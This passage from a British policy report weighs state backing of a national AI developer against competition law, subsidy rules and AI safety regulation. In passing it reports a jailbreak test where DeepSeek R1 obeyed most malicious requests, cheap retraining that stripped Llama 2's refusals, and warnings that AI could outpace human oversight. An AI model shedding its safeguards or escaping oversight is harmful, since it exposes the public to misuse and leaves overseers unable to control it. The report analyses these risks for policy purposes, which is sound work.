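| Agreements with laboratories | Help if they fix prices | Fail if Washington orders the cut-off | Fail | Fail, unless Britain holds a copy |
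| Bargaining power | Helps a little | May deter it | May deter it, but gives no replacement | Unreliable |
| Middle-power consortium | Helps once it has a good model | Works once it has a good model | Works, with a stronger claim on chips | Works if each member holds a copy and has chips |
| Downloaded open-weight models | Help a lot | Work for most routine tasks | Work, but fall behind within a year or so | Work if the chips are in Britain |

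Price rises are the easiest threat to deal with. If an American developer doubled its prices, a department could move its simpler work to an open-weight model and keep paying for the best model only for the work that needed it. Being able to switch would also help the department negotiate, so the fallback may save money even if no foreign government ever cuts Britain off.

Short cut-offs have already happened, and Britain should expect more. Coleman and Lawrence describe the current arrangement as a de facto licensing regime, in which the most capable models need Washington's consent. The fallback would again prevent most of the harm. Cyber defence is the main exception, because attackers may have a better model than defenders during the weeks of a cut-off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concedes that it can build Cyber Shield, its planned "sovereign" AI defence system, only in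 partnership with frontier laboratories.

In a war, the United States would most likely be on Britain's side, so a deliberate cut-off is less likely than scarcity. American forces might get priority for computing power, a blockade of Taiwan could stop the supply of chips, and an enemy could damage the transatlantic data cables. Britain would then have to rely on the chips and models already in the country, so a British developer that trained and ran its models in Texas would be little help.

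Britain would clearly need a developer under friendly control only if the United States cut off its access to frontier models for years. That would mean giving up sales to an ally, which seems unlikely unless Washington comes to treat frontier models as it treated nuclear secrets in 1946. Open-weight models would reduce the loss as long as foreign developers kept publishing them. If those developers stopped, Britain would need people who could train a successor. Those people could work in Toronto, Paris or Seoul, provided that Britain had a binding right to each new model and enough chips at home to run it.

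## What does backing a champion do to competition?

A state-backed British developer could give customers an alternative to a few American companies. It could also take investors, engineers and public contracts away from other British firms, and end up selling to a protected home market. The outcome depends on how many firms the state backs, whether newcomers can still apply, and whether buyers are free to choose another supplier. British law does fairly well at protecting foreign suppliers' right to compete for public contracts, but it does little to make ministers spread their support across several firms.

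### A new rival or a favoured one

A new supplier can help customers who never buy from it. If a bank pays an American developer £1 million a year and a British company offers a good enough model for £700,000, the bank can use that offer to ask for a discount without switching. But open-weight models already give the bank this bargaining power for routine work, and it couldn't credibly threaten to move its hardest work to a medium-sized British model. A champion probably adds most to competition where there are few suppliers now, as with AI chips and cloud services.

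Backing a champion harms competition when it uses up resources that other firms need. Start-ups have asked for far more public computing time than the state has to give, so an award to one company usually means a refusal for another. Staff are also scarce. A £10 million investment would pay 40 engineers £250,000 each for a year, but if half of them came from other British start-ups, public money would have helped to weaken those companies. Private investors may also assume that public contracts will follow public investment, and lose interest in the champion's rivals.

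Britain has spread its support fairly well so far. At least 14 companies have received support, and the fund has invested in both Fractile and OLIX, which compete directly in chips. This fits what Aghion and colleagues found, that subsidies do more for productivity when a state divides them among rivals. But the application round for free compute has closed, so a company founded this autumn can't get what its older rivals received.

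Even a champion's partners may want the freedom to buy elsewhere. The London Stock Exchange Group is a partner in Cosine's Lumen Sovereign model, but its *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026) argues that firms should be able to choose their technology providers "without undue restrictions". That freedom gives Cosine a good reason to make the model competitive.

### When help counts as a subsidy

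The Subsidy Control Act 2022 replaced the EU's state aid rules in Britain. The European Commission had to approve most large awards in advance under the EU rules, whereas the Act lets the public body giving the money judge for itself whether the award is lawful.

Support is a subsidy if it comes from public resources, gives particular firms an advantage they couldn't have got on market terms, and could affect competition, investment or trade. Free computing time counts as well as cash. If the state invests £10 million in one company's shares and gives it 1 million GPU hours, worth about £2 million, the size of the subsidy depends mainly on the price the state pays for the shares.

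| Terms of the £10 million investment | Subsidy in the shares | Subsidy in the compute | Total | Outside review under the 2022 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms as private investors | None | £2 million | £2 million | Not needed |
| State pays £10 million for shares worth £6 million | £4 million | £2 million | £6 million | Optional |
| No private investor would have bought the shares at any price | £10 million | £2 million | £12 million | Compulsory |

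The reviewer is the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Regulations made in 2022 required a public body to consult the unit about awards above £10 million, or £5 million in a few sensitive sectors such as steel. Ministers have since consulted on raising these thresholds. The unit normally has 30 working days to publish a report on the officials' reasoning. It can't forbid the award, so the public body can go ahead after waiting another five working days, however critical the report was.

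Officials must check all but very small subsidies against seven principles. A subsidy must serve a specific public objective by correcting a market failure or an unfairness. It must be proportionate and no larger than necessary, and it must change what the company does. It shouldn't normally pay for things the company would have bought anyway. Officials must also consider whether a less distorting measure would work, design the subsidy to limit harm to competition and investment within the UK, and conclude that its benefits outweigh its harms.

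To justify the GPU hours, officials could plausibly argue that other firms will learn from the research, a benefit private investors ignore. They would have to explain why the company needs a million hours when Cosine has half as many for a trillion-parameter model. The principle that a subsidy shouldn't cover costs the company would have paid anyway is harder to satisfy. A start-up with £5 million in the bank could probably meet it, but a company as well funded as Fractile probably couldn't. An open application round with published criteria would be easier to defend than a private offer to one firm.

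If the Sovereign AI Fund invests on commercial terms, as it says it does, the Act's principles don't apply to its equity investments, but it is then harder to show that the company needed public money.

### Who can object?

The business secretary, or anyone whose interests a subsidy may affect, can challenge it in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, so a rival AI developer could sue. The tribunal reviews whether the decision was lawful and rational, much as a court does in judicial review, and can order the company to repay the money. In 2025 it rejected a property investor's challenge to public loans for a property developer in Manchester. The combined authority that made the loans had argued that their terms were commercial.

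A rival usually has one month to challenge an award, starting from the date it appears in a public database that covers subsidies above £100,000. The fund doesn't have to list an investment it treats as commercial, and it doesn't disclose the size of its stakes. A rival may therefore know that the state has invested but not whether it paid too much. If the compute comes from a published scheme, the rival has to challenge the scheme instead of the individual award. A start-up that hopes to apply to the same fund next year also has a reason not to sue.

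The Act generally bans ministers from making a subsidy depend on the company using British goods or services, so they couldn't give a developer money on condition that it buys Fractile's chips. It also makes a failing champion harder to rescue, because a rescue subsidy normally has to be a temporary loan or guarantee while the company prepares a credible plan to recover. Such a rule might have prevented some of the later spending on British Leyland.

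Trade agreements also limit subsidies. The EU can respond with measures of its own if a British subsidy seriously harms its trade or investment. World Trade Organization subsidy rules cover goods such as chips, but mostly don't cover services such as access to an AI model. A £20 billion programme like the one technology executives requested in September might cause a trade dispute, though a £12 million award is very unlikely to.

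### Can the government simply buy British?

Procurement law applies only when a department wants to buy the company's products, so it doesn't cover buying shares or granting compute. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a central government department generally has to hold an open competition for contracts worth more than about £135,000 including VAT. It can't discriminate against suppliers from countries with which Britain has a procurement agreement. The main agreement, run by the World Trade Organization, includes the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but not China. A hospital therefore can't reserve a £2 million AI contract for British bidders.

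A hospital that needs a model to keep working without a foreign connection can make that a requirement, even if British companies find it easier to meet, provided that the need is real and any bidder may try to meet it. Mistral or Cohere could bid as well as Cosine. This is better for competition than a preference for British ownership. It also does more for sovereignty, because a British company reselling an American model would not meet the requirement.

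There are exceptions for national security, smaller contracts and some research. The research exception suits schemes like the government's £180 million competition for AI in public services, because departments can pay for work on an unproven product under looser rules. But a successful trial doesn't entitle the company to the full order. Unless officials designed the original competition to cover later purchases, they will usually have to hold another, which the start-up could lose to a larger company such as Microsoft.

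A foreign supplier that suspects favouritism can sue in the High Court, normally within 30 days. If it does so during the short waiting period before the department signs, the contract is automatically suspended. This risk makes many departments cautious about choosing an unusual supplier.

British firms complain that procurement favours foreign ones. City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI* reports that several participants at a parliamentary meeting said procurement was often skewed towards large overseas vendors. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, asked whether Britain was "importing capability by default". UKAI's members would win more contracts if ministers agreed with it, but large contracts with long lists of financial requirements do exclude young firms, whatever their nationality.

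### If two British champions merge

Governments have often tried to create champions through mergers, as Harold Wilson's government did with ICL and British Leyland. The CMA can now review a merger if the company being bought has UK turnover above £100 million. It can also review one that creates or increases a share of at least 25% of some British market, if one of the companies has UK turnover above £10 million. A newer test covers purchases by very large companies even when the target is small.

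These rules could miss the most important merger for British AI, one between Fractile and OLIX. It would probably escape review because both companies are young and unlikely to have £10 million of British sales yet. The Sovereign AI Fund owns shares in both, so it might profit from the end of a rivalry it helped fund. Ministers could still examine the deal under the National Security and Investment Act, but that Act covers national security, not competition.

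For larger companies, the CMA asks whether a merger would substantially lessen competition, and wanting a bigger British firm is no defence. Ministers can override the CMA only on public interest grounds listed in law, though they can add new ones with Parliament's approval. They added financial stability in 2008 to let Lloyds TSB buy the failing bank HBOS. Taxpayers eventually put about £20 billion into the combined bank. The European Commission blocked the merger of Siemens and Alstom in 2019, although French and German ministers wanted a European champion in rail.

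### The CMA's work on foundation models

The CMA began studying foundation models in 2023. In April 2024 it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It worried that these companies could restrict rivals' access to chips and data, use their existing products to steer customers towards their own AI, and use partnerships to neutralise potential competitors.

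Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five deals: Microsoft's with Mistral, Inflection and OpenAI, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. By March 2025 it had closed all five cases without blocking any deal or imposing conditions. It decided that four of the deals did not qualify for review under merger law. The exception was Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an American start-up. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024 and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger but found no serious threat to competition.

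Ministers have no clear way to stop a foreign company from hiring a British laboratory's researchers, but the CMA showed in its Inflection decision that it may treat the hiring of a whole team as a takeover. The CMA would still need to show harm to competition, which is difficult if the British company has few customers.

### Amazon, Microsoft and the cloud

The CMA has gone further on cloud services, which nearly every British AI company has to rent. After a long investigation, it concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power. Each has up to 40% of British cloud spending, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

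Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider for two main reasons. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their data centres, and software written for one cloud often needs expensive changes to run on another. Microsoft has a further advantage because it owns widely used business software. It charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of that software than it charges customers of its own cloud. A company that depends on Microsoft's database software may therefore pay more to run it on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

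The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets the CMA write binding rules for a very large technology firm. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those cases for the time being and accepted voluntary steps instead. Both companies will waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer moves even one service, and will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA said it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's software licences.

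The CMA therefore opened a case about Microsoft's business software in May, and in October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The CMA could then act on how Microsoft bundles its products and make it easier for other developers to connect to them, as Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* reports.

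This case may matter more to a British AI company than a £10 million investment. Office workers mostly want an assistant that can read their email, documents and calendar. If Microsoft's Copilot can do that easily and a British rival can't, the rival will struggle to win customers even with a better model. Rules on access would help every challenger, including American ones, and wouldn't require officials to choose a company.

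The CMA reported in October that Amazon and Microsoft could do more on cloud services. On 19 November it asked developers for evidence about two technical obstacles to using several clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Sixteen months after the investigation ended, neither company faces binding CMA rules on its cloud business.

### Has fear of losing investment softened enforcement?

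ai@cam argues that Britain sidelines competition policy when officials see it as a threat to inward investment. There is a good deal of circumstantial evidence for this. In January 2025, during the cloud investigation, ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, who had previously run Amazon's British business, as Data Center Dynamics' *Former Amazon boss joins CMA board in midst of cloud market investigation* reported. The government has also formally asked the CMA to support growth and the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

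Kip Meek, who chaired the cloud inquiry, left the CMA a year early in January 2026 over "glacially slow progress", according to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, *Why the CMA must act now on cloud*. The law firm Steptoe describes the March decision as part of a move from "ball-breaker to deal-maker" (*UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*). Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, objected that the CMA was regulating only some of the large companies' conduct (City AM, *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft amid cloud contract crackdown*).

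The CMA says in its defence that voluntary changes reach customers faster and that it can still open formal cases later. Gurr took no part in the March decision. The CMA has also moved fairly quickly against Microsoft, one of Britain's largest foreign investors, which had promised £22 billion of infrastructure in September 2025. Concern about investment has probably influenced how the CMA enforces the law, but it hasn't stopped the CMA from acting against Microsoft.

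The CMA also declines to favour British firms, saying that technology sovereignty and sponsoring domestic capability are matters for government. This is a sensible division of work, because companies could not trust a regulator that was also trying to help one of their rivals. But it means the CMA will try to make the cloud market easier to enter for British and foreign firms alike.

### Lock-in to Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon

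The state is itself a captive customer. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the public sector depends on a small number of large technology providers, "such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS" (Amazon's cloud business), and that the government "appears to be worryingly comfortable with this". They said adversaries could exploit dependence on overseas providers, and argued that truly sovereign alternatives would also help the economy.

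Lock-in builds up gradually. A hospital that adopts a data platform converts its records to fit, connects its other systems and trains its staff. When the contract ends, a rival has to offer savings large enough to cover the cost of undoing that work. The original supplier knows this and can raise its price by almost as much as switching would cost.

Nobody has a reliable figure for what this costs taxpayers. The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google, estimates that Microsoft's practices cost the public sector £60 million a year (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). That is about 0.2% of the £26 billion the public sector spends on digital technology each year. The estimate comes from Microsoft's competitors and leaves out Palantir and Amazon. MPs found that the government's data on its digital spending is inadequate,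 so ministers may not know how dependent they are.

Replacing an American supplier with a British one wouldn't solve this. A hospital locked in to Cosine would have the same weak bargaining position, although British courts and ministers would have more power over the supplier. Contracts can reduce the problem by requiring standard data formats, a tested way to move to another supplier and a fixed price for help with the move. Buyers can get these terms much more easily before signing than afterwards.

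### Who influences the decisions?

A champion policy gives companies a reason to spend money lobbying ministers. Cosine, BT and other companies that could expect contracts have asked for £20 billion of public support, and UKAI wants departments to buy more from its members. Large foreign suppliers lobby too, and usually have more staff to do it. Some smaller cloud companies complain that the biggest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*. Ministers need to talk to industry because officials can't judge a chip design by themselves, but ministers hear much less about the interests of companies that have yet to be founded.

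The most prominent dispute of 2026 concerned Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan. News emerged on 2 September that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives public money to ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Anthropic said the two roles wouldn't conflict, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*.

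Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest". In a letter of 4 September, she asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, in which the chair leaves the room for certain decisions (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Clifford decided to resign two days later. Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, then sent six more questions and asked the government to publish its assessment (Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)).

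The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, so the government had approved the arrangement before it became public. Clifford would stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. Until then, he had to avoid decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could not partner with the company and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald (2026) also asked officials to consider stronger rules on conflicts of interest. He did not include the August assessment in his letter or explain when recusal would be insufficient.

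None of the letters alleges that Clifford misused information or that ARIA favoured Anthropic. The concern about competition is that a funding agency learns British researchers' and start-ups' plans, sometimes years before they have a product, and a chair who joins one of their competitors still knows those plans. Recusing the chair from decisions does little about what the chair already knows. A waiting period between the two jobs would have dealt with that better, though it would also make public posts less attractive to people from the industry.

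## What does backing a champion do to AI safety?

A British developer would give ministers a company they could inspect and, if necessary, stop. It would also give them a reason to be lenient, as French ministers seem to have been in 2023. But British ministers have no champion to protect and have still put off a law on the most powerful models for more than two years, so depending on foreign developers can also make a government cautious about regulating.

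British governments have defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The definition covers both a model that helps someone make a weapon and one that ignores its instructions.

### What a home government can do

When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, the company disabled them within hours. Britain couldn't have forced it to do so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that most of the leading models are made by firms based in the United States and China, which are outside British jurisdiction. A company in London, by contrast, would have to obey a British court.

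The state would have even more control over a company that trained its models on Isambard-AI, because public engineers could halt a training run. Ministers could also ask for copies of the model saved at different points in training. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could then study how a dangerous ability develops, which is hard to do with a nearly finished model.

States that back developers have rarely attached safety conditions to their support. Canada made continued work with its AI Safety Institute a condition of investing in Cohere, but the published terms include no power to delay a release. France has announced no safety conditions for Mistral. Google has promised Britain's AISI "priority technical access" to its models although Britain has no stake in the company, so a government can get access without buying shares.

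Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan, also expected champions to give Britain influence over how the world governs AI. Yet Britain had no independent frontier developer when it hosted the first global AI safety summit in November 2023 and persuaded both the United States and China to sign its declaration. A champion would give Britain more to bargain with, because a country can ask more of others if it offers to slow down its own developer too. But the offer would provide little leverage if the developer were too far behind for anyone to worry about.

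### Would another developer speed up the race?

A developer that spends longer on testing gives its rivals time to catch up. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in 2013 as a race in which each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely.

A new developer's effect on safety testing depends on how far behind the leader it is. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the leader wants to test a new model for six months and its nearest rival is four months behind. If the leader insists on finishing first, it can test for at most four months. A new developer a year behind would not change that limit, but one two months behind would cut it to two months.

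A medium-sized British model would be too far behind to make OpenAI shorten its tests, and the gap could widen. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If that happens, the companies with the best models will benefit first.

Leading developers do respond to followers, at least to those near enough to take their customers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model close behind the leaders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that the company would bring forward some releases. That April, OpenAI wrote into its safety policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

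Ineffable Intelligence, which the Sovereign AI Fund has backed, could be an exception to the reassuring view of British developers. It is trying a different method from the leading developers, so it is hard to measure how far behind them it is. If the method works, the company could reach the frontier suddenly, with a kind of system that existing tests for language models don't suit.

Governments can race even if their companies are far apart in capability. Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos helped prompt South Korea's frontier project, and a British programme could have a similar effect on France or Japan.

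### Do followers cut corners?

A company that is behind has less money for safety work and more need to impress customers quickly. In 2025, the US government's AI testing centre tried a common jailbreak on a version of DeepSeek's R1, which complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government wants American models to win, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. xAI, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report and published one the following month.

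Cohere isn't at the frontier either, but it published its safety framework by the date developers had agreed at a summit in Seoul. This is some evidence that developers who are behind don't inevitably cut corners, though being behind makes it tempting.

A British champion could also weaken AISI, which would have to test it, by hiring away AISI's specialists. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). A team of 80 people training a national model would need many of the same skills, and a private company could pay more than the civil service does.

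### The state as investor and inspector

The US Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict of interest for two decades, because Congress had told it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the agency in two.

In Britain, the jobs of backing AI companies and checking their safety sit close together. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in the Cabinet Office, which announces the Sovereign AI Fund's investments, and he also speaks for the government on AI safety. Suppose AISI found a serious danger in Ineffable's model just before a funding round. Publishing the result could lower the value of taxpayers' shares and embarrass the minister who had praised the company. With a £10 million stake, the government would have little financial reason to withhold the result, but the embarrassment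 could be considerable.

In 2024 a Lords committee called the risk of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called for better governance and transparency in both the technology department and the institute. The dispute over Clifford's move to Anthropic suggests that this was good advice.

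### France and the EU AI Act

France is the best test of whether a champion changes a government's view of regulation. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, including identifying and reducing foreseeable risks.

Mistral was then a few weeks old. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. He warned that the Act could kill it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. Both men sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

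In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish a description of each model, and the law would apply to how people used it. The proposal was very close to the position of Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive.

The three governments didn't get their main demand. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for every developer of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. But it applied the safety duties only to models with "systemic risk", and presumed that a model posed such a risk if its training had taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral probably had no model that large at the time. Developers of open-weight models below the threshold were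 also exempt from some of the paperwork.

Eleven weeks later, Mistral released its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Several members of the European Parliament were furious because the case for lighter rules had relied on protecting an open European alternative to the American companies.

I think this was partly capture, because a former minister with a financial interest lobbied his old colleagues and his country adopted much the same position. But the three governments might have resisted the rules without Mistral, since Germany had its own hopes for Aleph Alpha and Italy joined in despite having no developer of similar standing. France's state investment bank was also just one of Mistral's many smaller investors. If Mistral did influence the French government, it was through national pride and personal connections,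 which a British champion could also draw on, however small the state's stake.

Mistral's safety record since then is mediocre. The company released its first model in September 2023 as a download with no built-in moderation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed that deadline. Three months later, the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were 60 times more likely than leading American ones to produce text about child sexual exploitation. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it has an interest in finding them, but this failure would be serious even if the true figure were much lower.

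The record improved after the law took shape. In July 2025 Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on safety. A week earlier, Mensch had signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A champion can evidently lobby against a rule and then accept it, so governments have good reason not to give way too early.

### Britain's missing law

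Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. Ministers then delayed, reportedly in part to stay aligned with Donald Trump's administration, and still hadn't introduced a bill by September 2026, as Heaton notes in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (2026).

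The government's priorities changed after the 2024 election. RUSI's *Shifting the UK’s AI Focus*, a commentary from a defence think tank, observed that safety no longer featured prominently in the January 2025 Action Plan, which put growth and sovereign capability first. A month later, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced its memorandum with Anthropic the same day.

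AISI's new name probably mattered less than critics feared, because the institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. On 29 November 2026, it wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this was highly uncertain (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

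Burnham responded with four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risk, and AI should serve the public good. He suggested that the experts could work inside the laboratories. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn the principles into an agreement called the Manchester Compact. At home, he has asked the companies to cooperate with AISI but hasn't required them to, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

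His ministers have been more reluctant to legislate. In April, Narayan said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. In September, he told MPs that he was considering the "full range of potential interventions" (Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he then said at the Labour conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In mid-October, senior officials admitted that the government hadn't decided how or when to act, according to Liam Byrne in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

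### Would a British law cost Britain access?

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also argued that a British law would have limited effect because American and Chinese companies dominate frontier AI (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

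The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, cites these figures as a warning against regulation. I read them as fairly reassuring. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain doesn't, yet the difference is only four percentage points, and developers have not abandoned Europe. A British law might do more harm than that, since the British market is smaller and easier to skip.

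Reynolds's objection doesn't apply to rules for companies that the state supports. Requiring Cosine to submit its models to AISI gives OpenAI no reason to withhold a model from Britain. Backing a champion would therefore let ministers try out safety rules without risking access to foreign models.

### AISI has money but few powers

According to HM Treasury, John Healey, the chancellor, gave AISI another £120 million in October 2026, twice what he added to the Sovereign AI Fund. That sum is also slightly more than the illustrative cost of one medium-sized national model. If Britain's main aim were to make AI safer worldwide, spending the money on AISI would probably do more good, because AISI examines models that many people use.

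AISI can examine those models only if their developers agree. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs found in 2024 that some developers had refused to let it test models before release. In January 2026 an MP asked which of four American companies had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on testing (Westminster Brief). Secrecy may help keep companies cooperative, but it also keeps the public from knowing which ones have refused. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1.

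The government has proposed one new power, in an amendment tabled on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water. Smith says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could count as a critical supplier, and so fall under the power, just because an energy company uses its model.

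The government has described the amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and consultation must follow. At the end of November the bill was still not law. The clause could eventually be important, but it covers cybersecurity, so it may not help with a model that gives advice on biological weapons.

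### The committee's ten gaps

The business committee published its report on AI safety on 18 November 2026. Its members praised AISI but pointed out that it isn't a regulator. They found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and five of them bear directly on what a state should ask of a champion:

- **Model access:** AISI has no legal right to see a model before its release.
- **Verification:** nobody independent has to check a developer's claims about safety.
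- **Incident reports:** developers don't have to tell the government when something goes badly wrong.
- **Power to stop:** ministers can't restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model.
- **Irreversible release:** there are too few safeguards on releases that no one can undo.

The other five concern how much risk society should accept, how companies use and contain models internally, what evidence they need before release, how to compensate victims and how to protect whistleblowers. The committee wants targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

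Peers had already asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Such a power would have limited effect on a foreign model, because ministers could order British companies to stop using it, but its developer could keep running it in Texas.

The government agrees with much of the diagnosis. Narayan told Parliament in October that Britain couldn't rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own systems, and Burnham's principles include independent checks and incident reports. But the government doesn't agree that these should be compulsory. In a Lords debate in June, one peer attributed this reluctance to a fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

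### What must a British developer do today?

Suppose Cosine finished its Lumen Sovereign model tomorrow and found that it was very good at hacking into banks. No British law written for AI would require the company to tell AISI, delay the release or accept an outside test. Its customers might choose to require some of this in their contracts.

General law imposes some duties on AI developers. A developer that trains on personal records must follow data protection law and report a serious leak of those records within 72 hours. Equality and consumer law apply to some uses of its model. A company that sells software for diagnosing patients must also satisfy the medical regulator.

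The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls this law "patchy and confused" and says no single body coordinates it. The committee adds that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital could therefore be liable for a fault that only Cosine could have found.

Copyright may be the biggest legal risk. Narayan, a minister, said at the Labour conference that copyright law currently made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, even though his government funds British developers. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating it. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime.

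A developer can also train abroad. Getty Images accepted that there was no evidence Stability AI had trained its model in Britain, so it dropped its claim that training on its pictures had infringed copyright. Copyright law therefore encourages British developers to use foreign data centres, where the state has less control over what they do.

The strictest safety duties on a British developer may come from the EU AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. A 90-day training run on all of Isambard-AI would exceed the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. The developer would then have to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the weights and report incidents. The largest British compute award provides about a seventh of the threshold, so most start-ups would have only the Act's lighter duties.

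### Open weights can't be recalled

Several proposals for a British national model would make it open-weight, which would help Britain keep using AI in a crisis and allow far more scrutiny. Outside researchers can examine the parameters for hidden behaviour and repeat the developer's safety tests. With a model like Switzerland's Apertus, they can also study the training data.

The disadvantage of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in June, copies would have remained on thousands of machines, and no government could have found them all.

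Safeguards in open-weight models are also easy to remove. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot so that it would rarely refuse harmful requests. A better defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some small models, which then resisted extensive attempts to retrain them. But someone who already has the missing information can still paste it into a prompt.

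How much danger an open-weight release adds depends on what people can already download. A weaker British model would give criminals little that Chinese open-weight models don't already offer. Releasing a British model at the frontier would be much more dangerous, and hard to reconcile with Burnham's aim of keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors".

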